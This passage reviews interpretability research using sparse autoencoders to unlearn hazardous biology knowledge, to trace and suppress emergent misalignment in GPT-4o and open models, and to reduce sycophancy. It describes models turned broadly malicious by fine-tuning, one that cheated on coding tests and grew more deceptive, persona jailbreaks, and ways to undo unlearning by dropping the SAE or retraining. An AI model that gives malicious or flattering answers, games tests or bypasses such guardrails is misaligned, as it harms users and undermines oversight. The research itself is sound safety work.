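For each method, the table gives the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% of the MMLU score. The dynamic method's WMDP score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the gain came from checking the prompt first, since strong clamps without that check also lowered MMLU accuracy. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for conditional clamping.

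However, the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they provide little evidence about whether the edited model can still answer ordinary questions about viruses or genetics, which are the most likely to trigger the edit by mistake. In another experiment, the researchers chose features by searching their labels for "Biology", and this version also beat RMU. An edit can therefore score well by suppressing biology in general, so a good score doesn't show that it targets weapons knowledge specifically.

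### Writing the edit into the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the SAE and so avoid these edits. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) therefore used SAE features to guide fine-tuning. It trained the model to keep selected features weak on hazardous text while leaving its activations on harmless text mostly unchanged. The trained model runs without an SAE.

They also tested ordinary high-school and college biology, which makes their results more informative about side effects:

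| Model and method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% |

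In both models, CRISP preserved knowledge of ordinary biology much better than RMU for a similar drop on WMDP. This is good evidence that SAE features can help limit the damage. CRISP still reduced the fluency of Llama's writing on related topics from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its advantage over other methods was smaller on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

Among the features that CRISP selected in Gemma, one had a label about flowers and another had a label about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the first also responded to text about viral replication and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism, so a search for alarming labels would have missed both.

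### Broad topics and narrow facts

A developer would like to remove a few dangerous procedures from a model and keep the rest of its biology knowledge, but narrow targets are harder for SAEs than broad ones. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, studied this with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Researchers teach a model these facts, then try to make it forget some authors and remember others. Standard SAE edits damaged the model's recall of the facts to be kept almost as much as its recall of those to be forgotten.

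Zehavi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to SAE training, which rewards reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations, while one author's details vary little. In one comparison, the main directions of the shared background had about 329 times the energy (average squared size) of the main directions of what remained of the target. They trained a new kind of SAE to separate the target from the background. Its edits were competitive with RMU on TOFU, but the researchers did not test it on WMDP.

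A larger SAE can also help, depending on the model. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, measured how much an edit worsened predictions on facts to be forgotten, divided by how much it worsened predictions on facts to be kept. Increasing the SAE from about 4,000 features to 64,000 raised this ratio from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0.

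### Removed knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

A lower multiple-choice score could mean that the knowledge is gone from the model, that it is present but unused on that kind of question, or that it is inactive until further training brings it back.

If a model knows a fraction *p* of the answers and guesses the rest evenly among four options, its expected score is

$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{4}$$

By this formula, Muhamed and colleagues' score of 29.64% corresponds to having the knowledge to answer about 6% of the questions, and RMU's 50% to about a third. But the formula assumes that the model uses that knowledge and guesses at random on the remaining questions. An edit that makes the model more likely to choose a wrong option can lower the score without removing any knowledge. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of the questions, so part of its low score may come from a change in how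 it answers multiple-choice questions.

Edits made while the model runs don't change its weights, so the knowledge is still there, even if the model scores near chance. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) used such an edit to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

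Fine-tuning the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Farrell and colleagues report that Arditi and Chughtai recovered a significant part of the knowledge after RMU by removing a single direction from the model's activations, so RMU can't have erased that part. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that CRISP may also leave some information behind, and they did not test whether an attacker could extract it.

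Muhamed and colleagues tested whether further training could restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP biology questions for ten rounds. The RMU model's score rose quickly and eventually passed the original model's score after the same training. The original model recovered more slowly when the dynamic guardrail was active only after training. Its score stayed near chance until about the seventh round when the guardrail was also active during training.

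The researchers trained the models on the same questions they used to measure recovery, so a model that had never known the answers could have learned them from that training. Retraining on some facts and testing on others that cannot be inferred from them would be more informative. If the score on the second set of facts also rose sharply, the model must have kept that knowledge.

Making unlearning resistant to retraining can lower a model's general performance. *SAUL* (2026) compared unlearning methods after tuning them all to score near chance on WMDP. The model unlearned with a method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, compared with 53.5% for a model unlearned with another method. Their WMDP scores were almost the same, so testing on WMDP alone would have missed the difference.

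How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If a company keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model, it may be enough that no prompt can bring out the knowledge, but the company would have to test free-text answers and jailbreaks as well as multiple-choice questions. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can remove a guardrail or retrain the model. Hatua and colleagues warn against describing such SAE edits as certified deletion.

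## OpenAI models, 2025: one feature behind both malice and undue validation

Further training can bring back knowledge that an edit had suppressed, and it can also give a model bad behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to look for its cause, and a later version of their method led to a feature that also makes a model endorse beliefs it ought to question.

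### Bad advice that spreads

Training on insecure code is one of many ways to make a model broadly misaligned. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers were subtle. In one, GPT-4o advised a person who often got nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand, even though aspirin thins the blood. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training it on right answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

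OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example. After GPT-4o was trained on bad car maintenance advice, it was asked for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with 44 prompts of this kind. Another model judged an answer misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers judged misaligned. They resampled incoherent answers so that garbled text would not count as malice.

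### From two million features to ten

The SAE had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after the bad training. Their search had four steps:

1. Average each feature's strength over the 44 prompts, before and after training on bad advice.
2. Rank the features by how much they rose, and keep the top 1,000.
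3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, find the largest push that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effects.

Each feature's number is its rank in step 2. The "toxic persona" feature, which has the most control over misalignment, is number 10. The other nine finalists rank between 31 and 573, so none of the nine features that rose more than the toxic persona feature made the final list. How much a feature rises evidently predicts its effect only weakly, and the search would have missed any powerful feature that ranked below 1,000.

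The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as two German servicemen in 1941 laughing about their attacks. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that have the model play a character without rules. Its peak strength separated these "persona" jailbreaks from ordinary instructions (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUROC 0.93). Most of the other finalists relate to sarcasm or fiction.

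This suggested that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including some who would give bad advice, and that training on bad advice strengthens those characters along with the rest of their behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by turning the feature up in the original model. The wrong answers in the training data became more probable and nearly all the sets of right answers became less probable, so training on wrong answers would tend to strengthen the feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence by extracting the persona directions from a model before the bad training and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions.

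### Turning the toxic persona feature up and down

Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o give exaggeratedly villainous answers. When it was offered one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. According to OpenAI, turning the feature down in the misaligned models removed almost all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but not all of that caused by training on bad legal advice.

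The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations had included no experiment like this one, in which the unedited model often behaved badly and turning down a feature associated with bad behaviour reduced the problem. However, Wang and colleagues accepted up to 10% incoherent answers whether they steered the feature up or down. OpenAI notes that some steered answers end abruptly and that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument".

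The toxic persona feature also controls only some kinds of harm. On a wider set of 179 prompts, turning it up made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong. A feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Turning down only the toxic persona feature might therefore stop a model from suggesting bank robbery but not from giving wrong medical advice.

Turning the feature down might also make persona jailbreaks more effective. The feature responds to these jailbreaks, so the model may use it to detect them, much as a general harm feature seemed to support refusal in Sonnet. The 44 prompts would be unlikely to reveal this problem because they are mostly plain questions.

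### An early warning and a cheap repair

Wang and colleagues also used the feature as a detector, without editing it. In their main comparison, the increase in its strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the feature rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero for misalignment too, although other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

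The detector can miss problems, though. Training on human-written answers sometimes produced a mixture of incoherent and mildly malicious text, but the feature's activation hardly changed. False alarms are also possible. Arditi and Chen looked for similar features in two smaller open models in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations of the features they identified as relevant to misalignment rose most after training on bad medical advice, but also rose surprisingly far after training on good advice.

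Repairing the model was easy and did not need an SAE. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. Some other bad behaviours in the wider test also remained above their original rates after 180 training steps.

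Developers may be able to avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping early usually prevented it and kept more than 90% of the performance on the intended task, so feature edits should be compared with this simpler option.

### Helpful assistant features that fall

Training on bad advice strengthens some features and weakens others. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupre la Tour strengthened each of the 1,000 features that had weakened most in the misaligned models.

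The feature whose activation had fallen the most was also the best at repairing the misaligned models. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every one of them, while all the other features that repaired the models increased incoherence. GPT-5 labelled the web pages that activate this feature "instructional explanatory content". In chats, the feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and Dupre la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

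Turning down many of the best repairing features in the original GPT-4o produced only limited misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature could both cause misalignment and repair it. Dupre la Tour concludes that the toxic persona feature drives misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it. If so, a developer who searched only for features that can cause malice would miss some of the best ones for stopping it.

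Cho and colleagues had likewise found that strengthening helpful features worked better than subtracting unhelpful ones. But changing the assistant persona feature also has side effects. Turning it up made answers clear, neutral and practical, while turning it down made them creative and whimsical. Turning it up therefore suits requests for advice, but could be a nuisance to someone who wants a poem or a convincing villain. The misalignment and incoherence scores would not reflect this.

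### Comparing attribution between good and bad answers

The searches so far started with features whose strength had changed during training. This approach needs two closely related models and can miss the features that matter most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method that needs only the misaligned model.

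The method works because a misaligned model does not always misbehave. If researchers sample several answers to one prompt, some will be bad and others acceptable. They then look for features that were already active while the model read the prompt and that made a bad answer more likely than an acceptable one.

Removing each of about two million features in turn would take far too many runs of the model, so they estimate the effects with attribution. For feature *i* and token *t* of the prompt, the estimate is

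$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here *a_t* is the activation at that token, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *d_i* is the feature's direction. *g_t* is the gradient, which measures how the loss on the whole answer changes as the activation changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. Attribution is high when the activation lies further along the feature's direction than average and pushing it further would make the answer more probable.

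Dupre la Tour and Mossing compute this for the bad answer, subtract the value for the good answer, and average over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. Because the two answers follow the same prompt, the activations on that prompt are identical. Only the gradients differ:

$$\delta^{\text{bad}}_{i,t}-\delta^{\text{good}}_{i,t} = -\big((g^{\text{bad}}_t-g^{\text{good}}_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

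Suppose the activation at one token is 3 units above average along a feature's direction. The gradient along that direction is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, so the attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. Moving the activation back to average along that direction should make the bad answer about 2.5 times less likely relative to the good one (*e*^0.9 ≈ 2.5).

A feature for medical vocabulary might be 10 units above average, with a gradient of −0.01 for both answers. Each attribution would be 0.1, and the difference would be zero. If this feature had risen sharply during training, a comparison of activations would rank it near the top, although it favours neither answer. Comparing attribution tends to find more causal features because it isolates what favours the bad answer, whereas a change in activation includes everything the model learned during training.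 Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this advantage to grow when training is broader and changes more features for unrelated reasons.

The researchers tested the top 100 features from each method by steering. In both cases they studied, more of the features chosen by attribution could move a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

Like the simpler form of attribution, the estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes as the feature is removed. It also uses the activation's position along the feature's direction instead of the strength that the SAE's encoder computes, so another feature with a similar direction can contribute to the score. Because the estimate covers only the prompt, it would miss a feature that becomes active halfway through an answer.

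### Malice and undue validation

In one case study, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Many of the top features promoted words that fit the misaligned behaviour, such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

The other case study was about a form of sycophancy in which the model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers. Again, many of the top features could steer this model towards better answers, or steer a separate, well-behaved model towards undue validation.

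The same feature ranked first in both cases and was also the strongest at causing either behaviour. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say whether the 40% is in percentage points or a relative increase.

They call it the "provocative" feature. The evidence that it matters is better than for most features in earlier experiments, because it comes from both attribution and steering. Attribution indicates that the feature contributed to bad answers in models that nobody was steering. Steering shows that it can produce the same behaviours in a model that does not normally have them. However, they did not report checking the attribution estimates against real ablations, and the 53% and 40% both come from turning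 the feature up. They give no figures for turning it down, which is what a developer would want to do.

The misalignment figure may also partly reflect the style of the answers. GPT-5 described the steered answers as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. A grader looking for malice would probably mark many such answers as misaligned, even if the model had not become more willing to help with a crime.

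### Would the label have given it away?

Based on the passages that activate the feature most, GPT-5 described it as long-form political argument, including "emotionally charged public commentary". Someone searching a list of labels for the cause of sycophancy would almost certainly have skipped it, and might have skipped it when looking for malice too.

The words the feature promotes are more helpful. They include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", which at least suggest hostility. Nothing in them suggests agreeing too readily with a user, and "provocative" sounds closer to the opposite. One possible link is intensity. A model that uses extreme language may endorse a user's grievance as forcefully as it would denounce an enemy, and the promoted words also include "utterly" and "embrace". This is only a guess, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the overlap surprising.

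Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, has a feature with a similar mixture. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that, of the features they tested, one labelled "Propagandistic Praise" caused the most misalignment. Turning it up made 24.58% of the answers misaligned, slightly more than training on bad medical advice did. Arditi and Chen had already described the same feature, number 130649, as detecting grandiose and supremacist language, so a reader could class it as flattery or extremism depending on which label they saw.

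### What a shared cause means for an edit

If one feature contributes to both malice and undue validation, turning it down might reduce both. But the overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to change only one of these behaviours or study sycophancy by itself. A rise in the feature's activation also would not show which of the two problems had appeared.

The provocative feature presumably has legitimate uses as well. People ask models to draft angry letters to landlords, summarise political speeches and argue one side of a debate, and a model with less of this feature might do these things badly. An edit meant to reduce sycophancy might even make the model less likely to tell a user bluntly that a plan is unacceptable. Nobody has reported testing these possibilities.

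The provocative feature is only one cause of each behaviour, since many others in the top 100 also had effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report how much the two lists overlap below first place. If they overlap heavily, malice and undue validation may be closely connected throughout the model. If they do not, a developer could leave the provocative feature alone and edit features that affect only sycophancy, though the effect would be weaker.

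Research on steering vectors suggests similar connections. Siu and colleagues found a link between refusal and sycophancy, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors built for general roles change sycophancy about as well as vectors built for that purpose.

### Replications in open-weight models

Arditi and Chen set ten features to zero at a single layer in each of their two models. Misalignment fell considerably but did not disappear, and the answers remained coherent. One of the ten Llama features responded to scams and fraud. Because this edit is gentler than a large negative push, the drop in misalignment is fairly good evidence that the misaligned models were using some of these features.

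Vetter and colleagues ran a larger replication in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on bad medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. They selected 126 features whose labels looked relevant, and 25 of these could cause misalignment in a well-behaved model with no more than 10% of answers becoming incoherent.

They also ran a control that many earlier experiments lacked. In three of the models, they steered with 50 features chosen at random from those that had changed most during training. The highest rate of misaligned answers from a random feature averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had selected. So the labels helped narrow the search, even though most features with promising labels did not work.

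The rise in a feature's strength was again a weak predictor of its effect. In Gemma 2 9B, a "Sarcastic Praise" feature was among the five that rose most after all three kinds of bad training, and turning it up made about 10% of answers misaligned. A feature for villainous declarations ranked between 74th and 330th by the size of its rise, but turning it up made about 36% of answers misaligned.

A feature's ability to cause misalignment was also a poor predictor of its ability to stop it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for three Gemma 3 27B features.

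| Feature | Turned up in the well-behaved model | Turned down after bad medical advice | Turned down after bad legal advice | Turned down after bad security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | not given | 35.00 | 25.42 | 27.08 |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08 | 5.42 | 16.25 | 6.25 |
| Lethal force advocacy | 12.50 | 23.33 | 22.08 | 21.25 |
| AI colonisation briefing | 4.38 | 4.17 | 8.75 | 7.08 |

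The feature about AI and space colonisation was the weakest of the nine that could cause misalignment in this model, but it was the best at suppressing misalignment after bad medical or legal advice. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Vetter and colleagues report the best of several steering strengths for each feature, measured on only eight questions with 30 answers each. The differences are still much too large to be noise.

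Their experiments also supported the finding about protective features. Turning up a feature labelled "Polite uncertainty markers" in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment after bad medical advice from 27.5% to 1.25%.

Finally, they fine-tuned three of the models on web pages that strongly activate the harmful features. Training on pages written by people made at most 4.58% of answers misaligned, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. Training on artificial questions and answers based on the same pages made up to 10.42% of answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. A developer who filtered training data by these features alone would therefore discard a lot of text that does little harm in its original form.

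### What else the researchers measured

These studies checked for side effects to very different degrees.

| Study | Edit against misalignment | Other results reported for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Turned persona features down | Incoherence |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Turned assistant features up | Incoherence, and a description of style |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Steered with features chosen by attribution | None |
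| Arditi and Chen | Set ten features to zero | Coherence |
| Vetter and colleagues | Turned harmful features down or protective ones up | Incoherence |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Penalised 20 features during training | Incoherence, refusals and the trained task |

Coherence is a weak substitute for a test of ability, as the results for Phi-3 Mini showed, and the edits sometimes reduced even that. In the Gemma 3 model trained on bad security advice, the two best edits in the earlier table raised the share of incoherent answers from 3.75% to 10%.

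In the fullest check, *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used features to prevent misalignment instead of editing it away afterwards. They found 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then trained the model on bad advice, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. They wanted the model to give bad advice in the one field it was trained on and behave normally everywhere else.

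Misalignment fell by 93%, averaged over six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14%. Refusals stayed rare in the main experiment. The features were chosen without the test prompts, which makes these results more convincing than if the same prompts had been used for both selection and testing. Choosing features only by how much their strength had changed gave a smaller benefit.

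With longer training, misalignment gradually came back even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on this misaligned model and found other features at the same layer that could now steer it. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training, but they had found the new ones only after the model became misaligned again.

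## Open models: does an edit separate flattery from warranted agreement?

Researchers at OpenAI found a feature that contributes to both malice and undue validation, but they did not check whether editing it would stop a model from agreeing with users who are right. Most tests of sycophancy could not reveal this problem because the users in them are nearly always wrong, so a model that disagreed with everybody would get an excellent score. Researchers have to measure warranted and unwarranted agreement before and after an edit to find out whether it reduces sycophancy or agreement in general.

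A 2024 experiment gave an early hint that flattery and warranted agreement are hard to separate. Researchers computed a sycophancy steering vector for Phi-3 Mini and approximated it with three SAE features, none of them clearly about flattery. One responded to answers (some of them wrong), one to repeated phrases, and one to multiple-choice questions that already had an answer. The full vector made the model agree, in rather garbled text, that everyone should eat candy for every meal. With the three-feature version, the model often began by agreeing and then explained why candy is a bad diet.

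One of these features was most active on the correct option for 56.1% of MMLU questions, so a vector meant to capture sycophancy seems to have also contained some information about whether an answer was right. The feature identified correct answers much less reliably on TruthfulQA. In Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced the vector's effect.

### Features for being spoken to

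*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026), the fullest SAE study of sycophancy in open models, began with features for addressivity, the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for the way an utterance is directed at someone. Chat training teaches a model to reply to a person and satisfy that person's preferences, so the researchers suspected that features for being in a conversation would influence sycophancy, but only after such training.

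They used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base and a chat version. To find the features, they gave a model the same content with and without a cue that someone was being addressed. They tried three kinds of cue:

- the model's own chat format, compared with formats it was not trained on;
- an instruction to respond to what the user says, compared with an instruction to continue the text;
- an opinion in the first person ("I think the answer is B"), compared with the same opinion from a friend or colleague.

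For each feature *j*, they averaged its strength over the tokens of each response, and then compared the two sets of responses:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+}\bar z_j(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-}\bar z_j(x)$$

*D*⁺ is the set of inputs with the cue, *D*⁻ is the set without it, and *z̄_j* is the average strength of feature *j*. For each cue, they kept the feature with the highest Δ, which I call the conversation feature, and the one with the lowest Δ, which I call the text feature.

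To choose a layer, they removed each candidate direction from the model's weights and tested whether the model could still tell whom the next message in a four-person chat was addressed to. They picked the layer where the removal reduced this ability the most. They used no measure of sycophancy to choose the feature or layer, which makes the later results more convincing. Contrast sets with new wording led to the same features. They tuned only the steering strength on sycophancy, using 100 examples from the evaluation set and requiring MMLU accuracy to stay within 5% of its original level.

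To reduce sycophancy, Sun and colleagues added the direction of the text feature rather than subtracting that of the conversation feature. Cho and colleagues, and later OpenAI, had also got good results by strengthening a feature for something other than the unwanted behaviour.

### How much sycophancy fell

The table shows results for the cue based on instructions, which had the largest effects overall. The first row gives the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones when a user asked whether it was sure. The next two rows use posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They show, in percentage points, how much more often the model validated the poster or accepted the poster's framing than human commenters did. The last row comes from debates in which the user keeps disagreeing with a position assigned to the model.

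| Measure | Gemma, no edit | Gemma, text feature | Gemma, conversation feature | Llama, no edit | Llama, text feature | Llama, conversation feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 75.5% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 72.1% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Excess validation | 50.2 | 41.2 | 81.0 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 62.3 |
| Excess acceptance of framing | 24.3 | 14.4 | 36.6 | 35.8 | 21.6 | 45.6 |
| Turns before changing position | 3.18 | 3.76 | 2.39 | 2.77 | 3.46 | 2.17 |

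Across all three cues and ten measures, 58 of 60 comparisons in the Gemma chat model and 54 of 60 in the Llama chat model were statistically significant in the expected direction. In the base models, none of the 32 comparisons for Gemma and 4 of the 32 for Llama were. This study started with models that were often sycophantic and made them less so, unlike the Claude 3 Sonnet demonstration, which showed a single flattering answer.

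Editing the text features had small measured side effects. The edits in the table hardly changed either model's MMLU accuracy or its scores for multi-turn conversation, and Llama's instruction-following score rose from 26.9 to 29.9. Strengthening Gemma's conversation feature had a larger side effect, reducing MMLU accuracy from 71.5% to 66.6%.

Sun and colleagues also steered with random features at the same layers and strengths, and concluded that these had no comparable effect. Their results support this fairly clearly for validation, where random features left Llama's excess validation at about 46 points, compared with 25 for the text feature. The support is weaker for framing, where random features lowered Gemma's score to about 17 and Llama's to about 27, well over half the reduction from the chosen features. Some of this drop may reflect which examples were used, because the random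 features were tested on only 100 examples per benchmark, while the unedited scores printed beside them appear to come from the full benchmarks. Gemma's small improvement in keeping correct answers was within the range that random features produced.

### Only users who were wrong

Every Reddit post in this benchmark came from someone human readers had judged to be in the wrong, so the scores can't show whether the edited model would also withhold support from someone who had behaved well. The pushback test has the same limitation because it counts only answers that were correct to begin with.

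In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues gave each model a question, stated a wrong answer as the user's belief, and asked whether the user was right. Strengthening a conversation feature taken from the base model raised the share of "yes" answers by 36 percentage points in Gemma's chat version and by 2.5 in its base version. The researchers did not also test warranted agreement by putting the correct answer into the same prompt, so the results don't show whether the feature promotes agreement with wrong users or agreement in general.

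They did test whether the addressee's identity matters, by training two Gemma base models on conversations in which the user was always called John. The models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names, which supports their view that having an addressee matters more than who the addressee is. But users who are right are addressees too, so there is no obvious reason why an edit that weakens the signal that someone is being addressed would preserve agreement with them.

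### Changing an answer for good reasons

Holding firm under pushback is only desirable when the model is right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) measured how Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B responded to pushback on both correct and incorrect answers. A model answered a trivia question, a scripted user objected, and the model answered again. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When it was wrong, they switched to the correct one 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

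Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then loses 42% of its correct answers and fixes 13% of its wrong ones when users object. It ends with about 45 correct answers. An edit that made it ignore all objections would keep it at 70, so overall accuracy would improve greatly even though the model would also ignore every user who was right to object. The scripted objections also gave no evidence or alternative answer. A fairer test of openness to correction would include users who explain the mistake.

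The most effective kind of pressure differed between the two models. Simple doubt worked better than an emotional appeal on Qwen (49.7% versus 37.7%), while the emotional appeal worked better on Llama (52.4% versus 37.8%). An edit tested against one kind of pressure in one model may therefore do much less against another kind or in another model.

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction in the residual stream that predicts whether a model will give in. In a pilot with 13 questions, a difference between averages seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, on questions they had not used to compute the direction. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same method perfectly detected whether an objection was present, so it can find a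 direction when there is a strong one.

They did not steer the models, and their result covers only one position in the text, two very small models, and directions computed without an SAE. The result is still a good reason to distrust a "sycophancy direction" that researchers have tested only on the examples used to build it.

### Two kinds of agreement and one steering vector

A model might represent warranted and unwarranted agreement differently even if a simple vector does not separate them. Aamir and Bin Adil describe earlier work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. Buchan (2026) tested whether a steering vector can use such a difference in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*.

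The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 25 topics, each with two opposing statements. The model was told to act as a friend in a casual conversation, in which the user gave one of the two statements as their own view and asked whether the model agreed. If the model agreed both that cats are better pets than dogs and that dogs are better pets than cats, it was probably going along with the user. If it agreed that the Earth is round and rejected the claim that it is flat, its agreement was warranted. With only one statement per topic, a stable opinion can be mistaken for sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but only 16% of the time that films are better than books.

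Buchan computed the vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, then added it at layer 8. At the main steering strength, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%, while agreement with true statements fell by 14% from 96%. The 14% figure appears to leave out a statement about dinosaurs that the unedited model accepted only 55% of the time. Across all six true statements, agreement fell by 20%.

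The edit therefore reduced sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement, but it also made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round. The usual test, in which the user says the Earth is flat, would have missed this because the model almost never agreed with false statements even before the edit.

### Why equal projections need not mean equal effects

To see whether the model represented sycophantic and factual agreement differently, Buchan found the main directions along which its activations varied in each case. The two sets of directions overlapped about half as much as they did when the examples were split at random (0.15 against 0.32, where 1 means identical). But the steering vector lay almost equally in both, with about 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic set and 33% in the factual one.

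A simplified version with one direction for each kind of agreement shows why this is a problem. Let *s* be the direction for sycophantic agreement and *f* the one for factual agreement, both of length one. If the agreement vector *v* has a projection of 0.7 on each, subtracting it with strength 2 gives

$$(x-2v)\cdot s = x\cdot s - 1.4, \qquad (x-2v)\cdot f = x\cdot f - 1.4$$

Both kinds of agreement fall by 1.4. No choice of strength helps, because changing the strength always changes the two by the same amount.

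A different vector could reduce only sycophantic agreement. If *s* and *f* are at right angles, *w* = *v* − 0.7*f* has a projection of 0.7 on *s* and zero on *f*. Subtracting it with strength 2 would lower sycophantic agreement by 1.4 and leave factual agreement unchanged. This would be harder in a real model, where each kind of agreement involves many directions and some of them overlap.

The equal projections also don't explain the difference in behaviour. Buchan suspects that it arises later, as the model generates its answer, or in a few attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). A simpler possibility is that the model's tendency to agree is stronger for the true statements. Suppose it answers yes whenever some score is above zero, and the score is 1 for cats and 5 for a round Earth. Lowering both by 1.4 changes only the answer about cats. The starting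 rates would hardly reveal this difference, because a model can answer yes 20 times out of 20 whether the score is slightly or far above zero.

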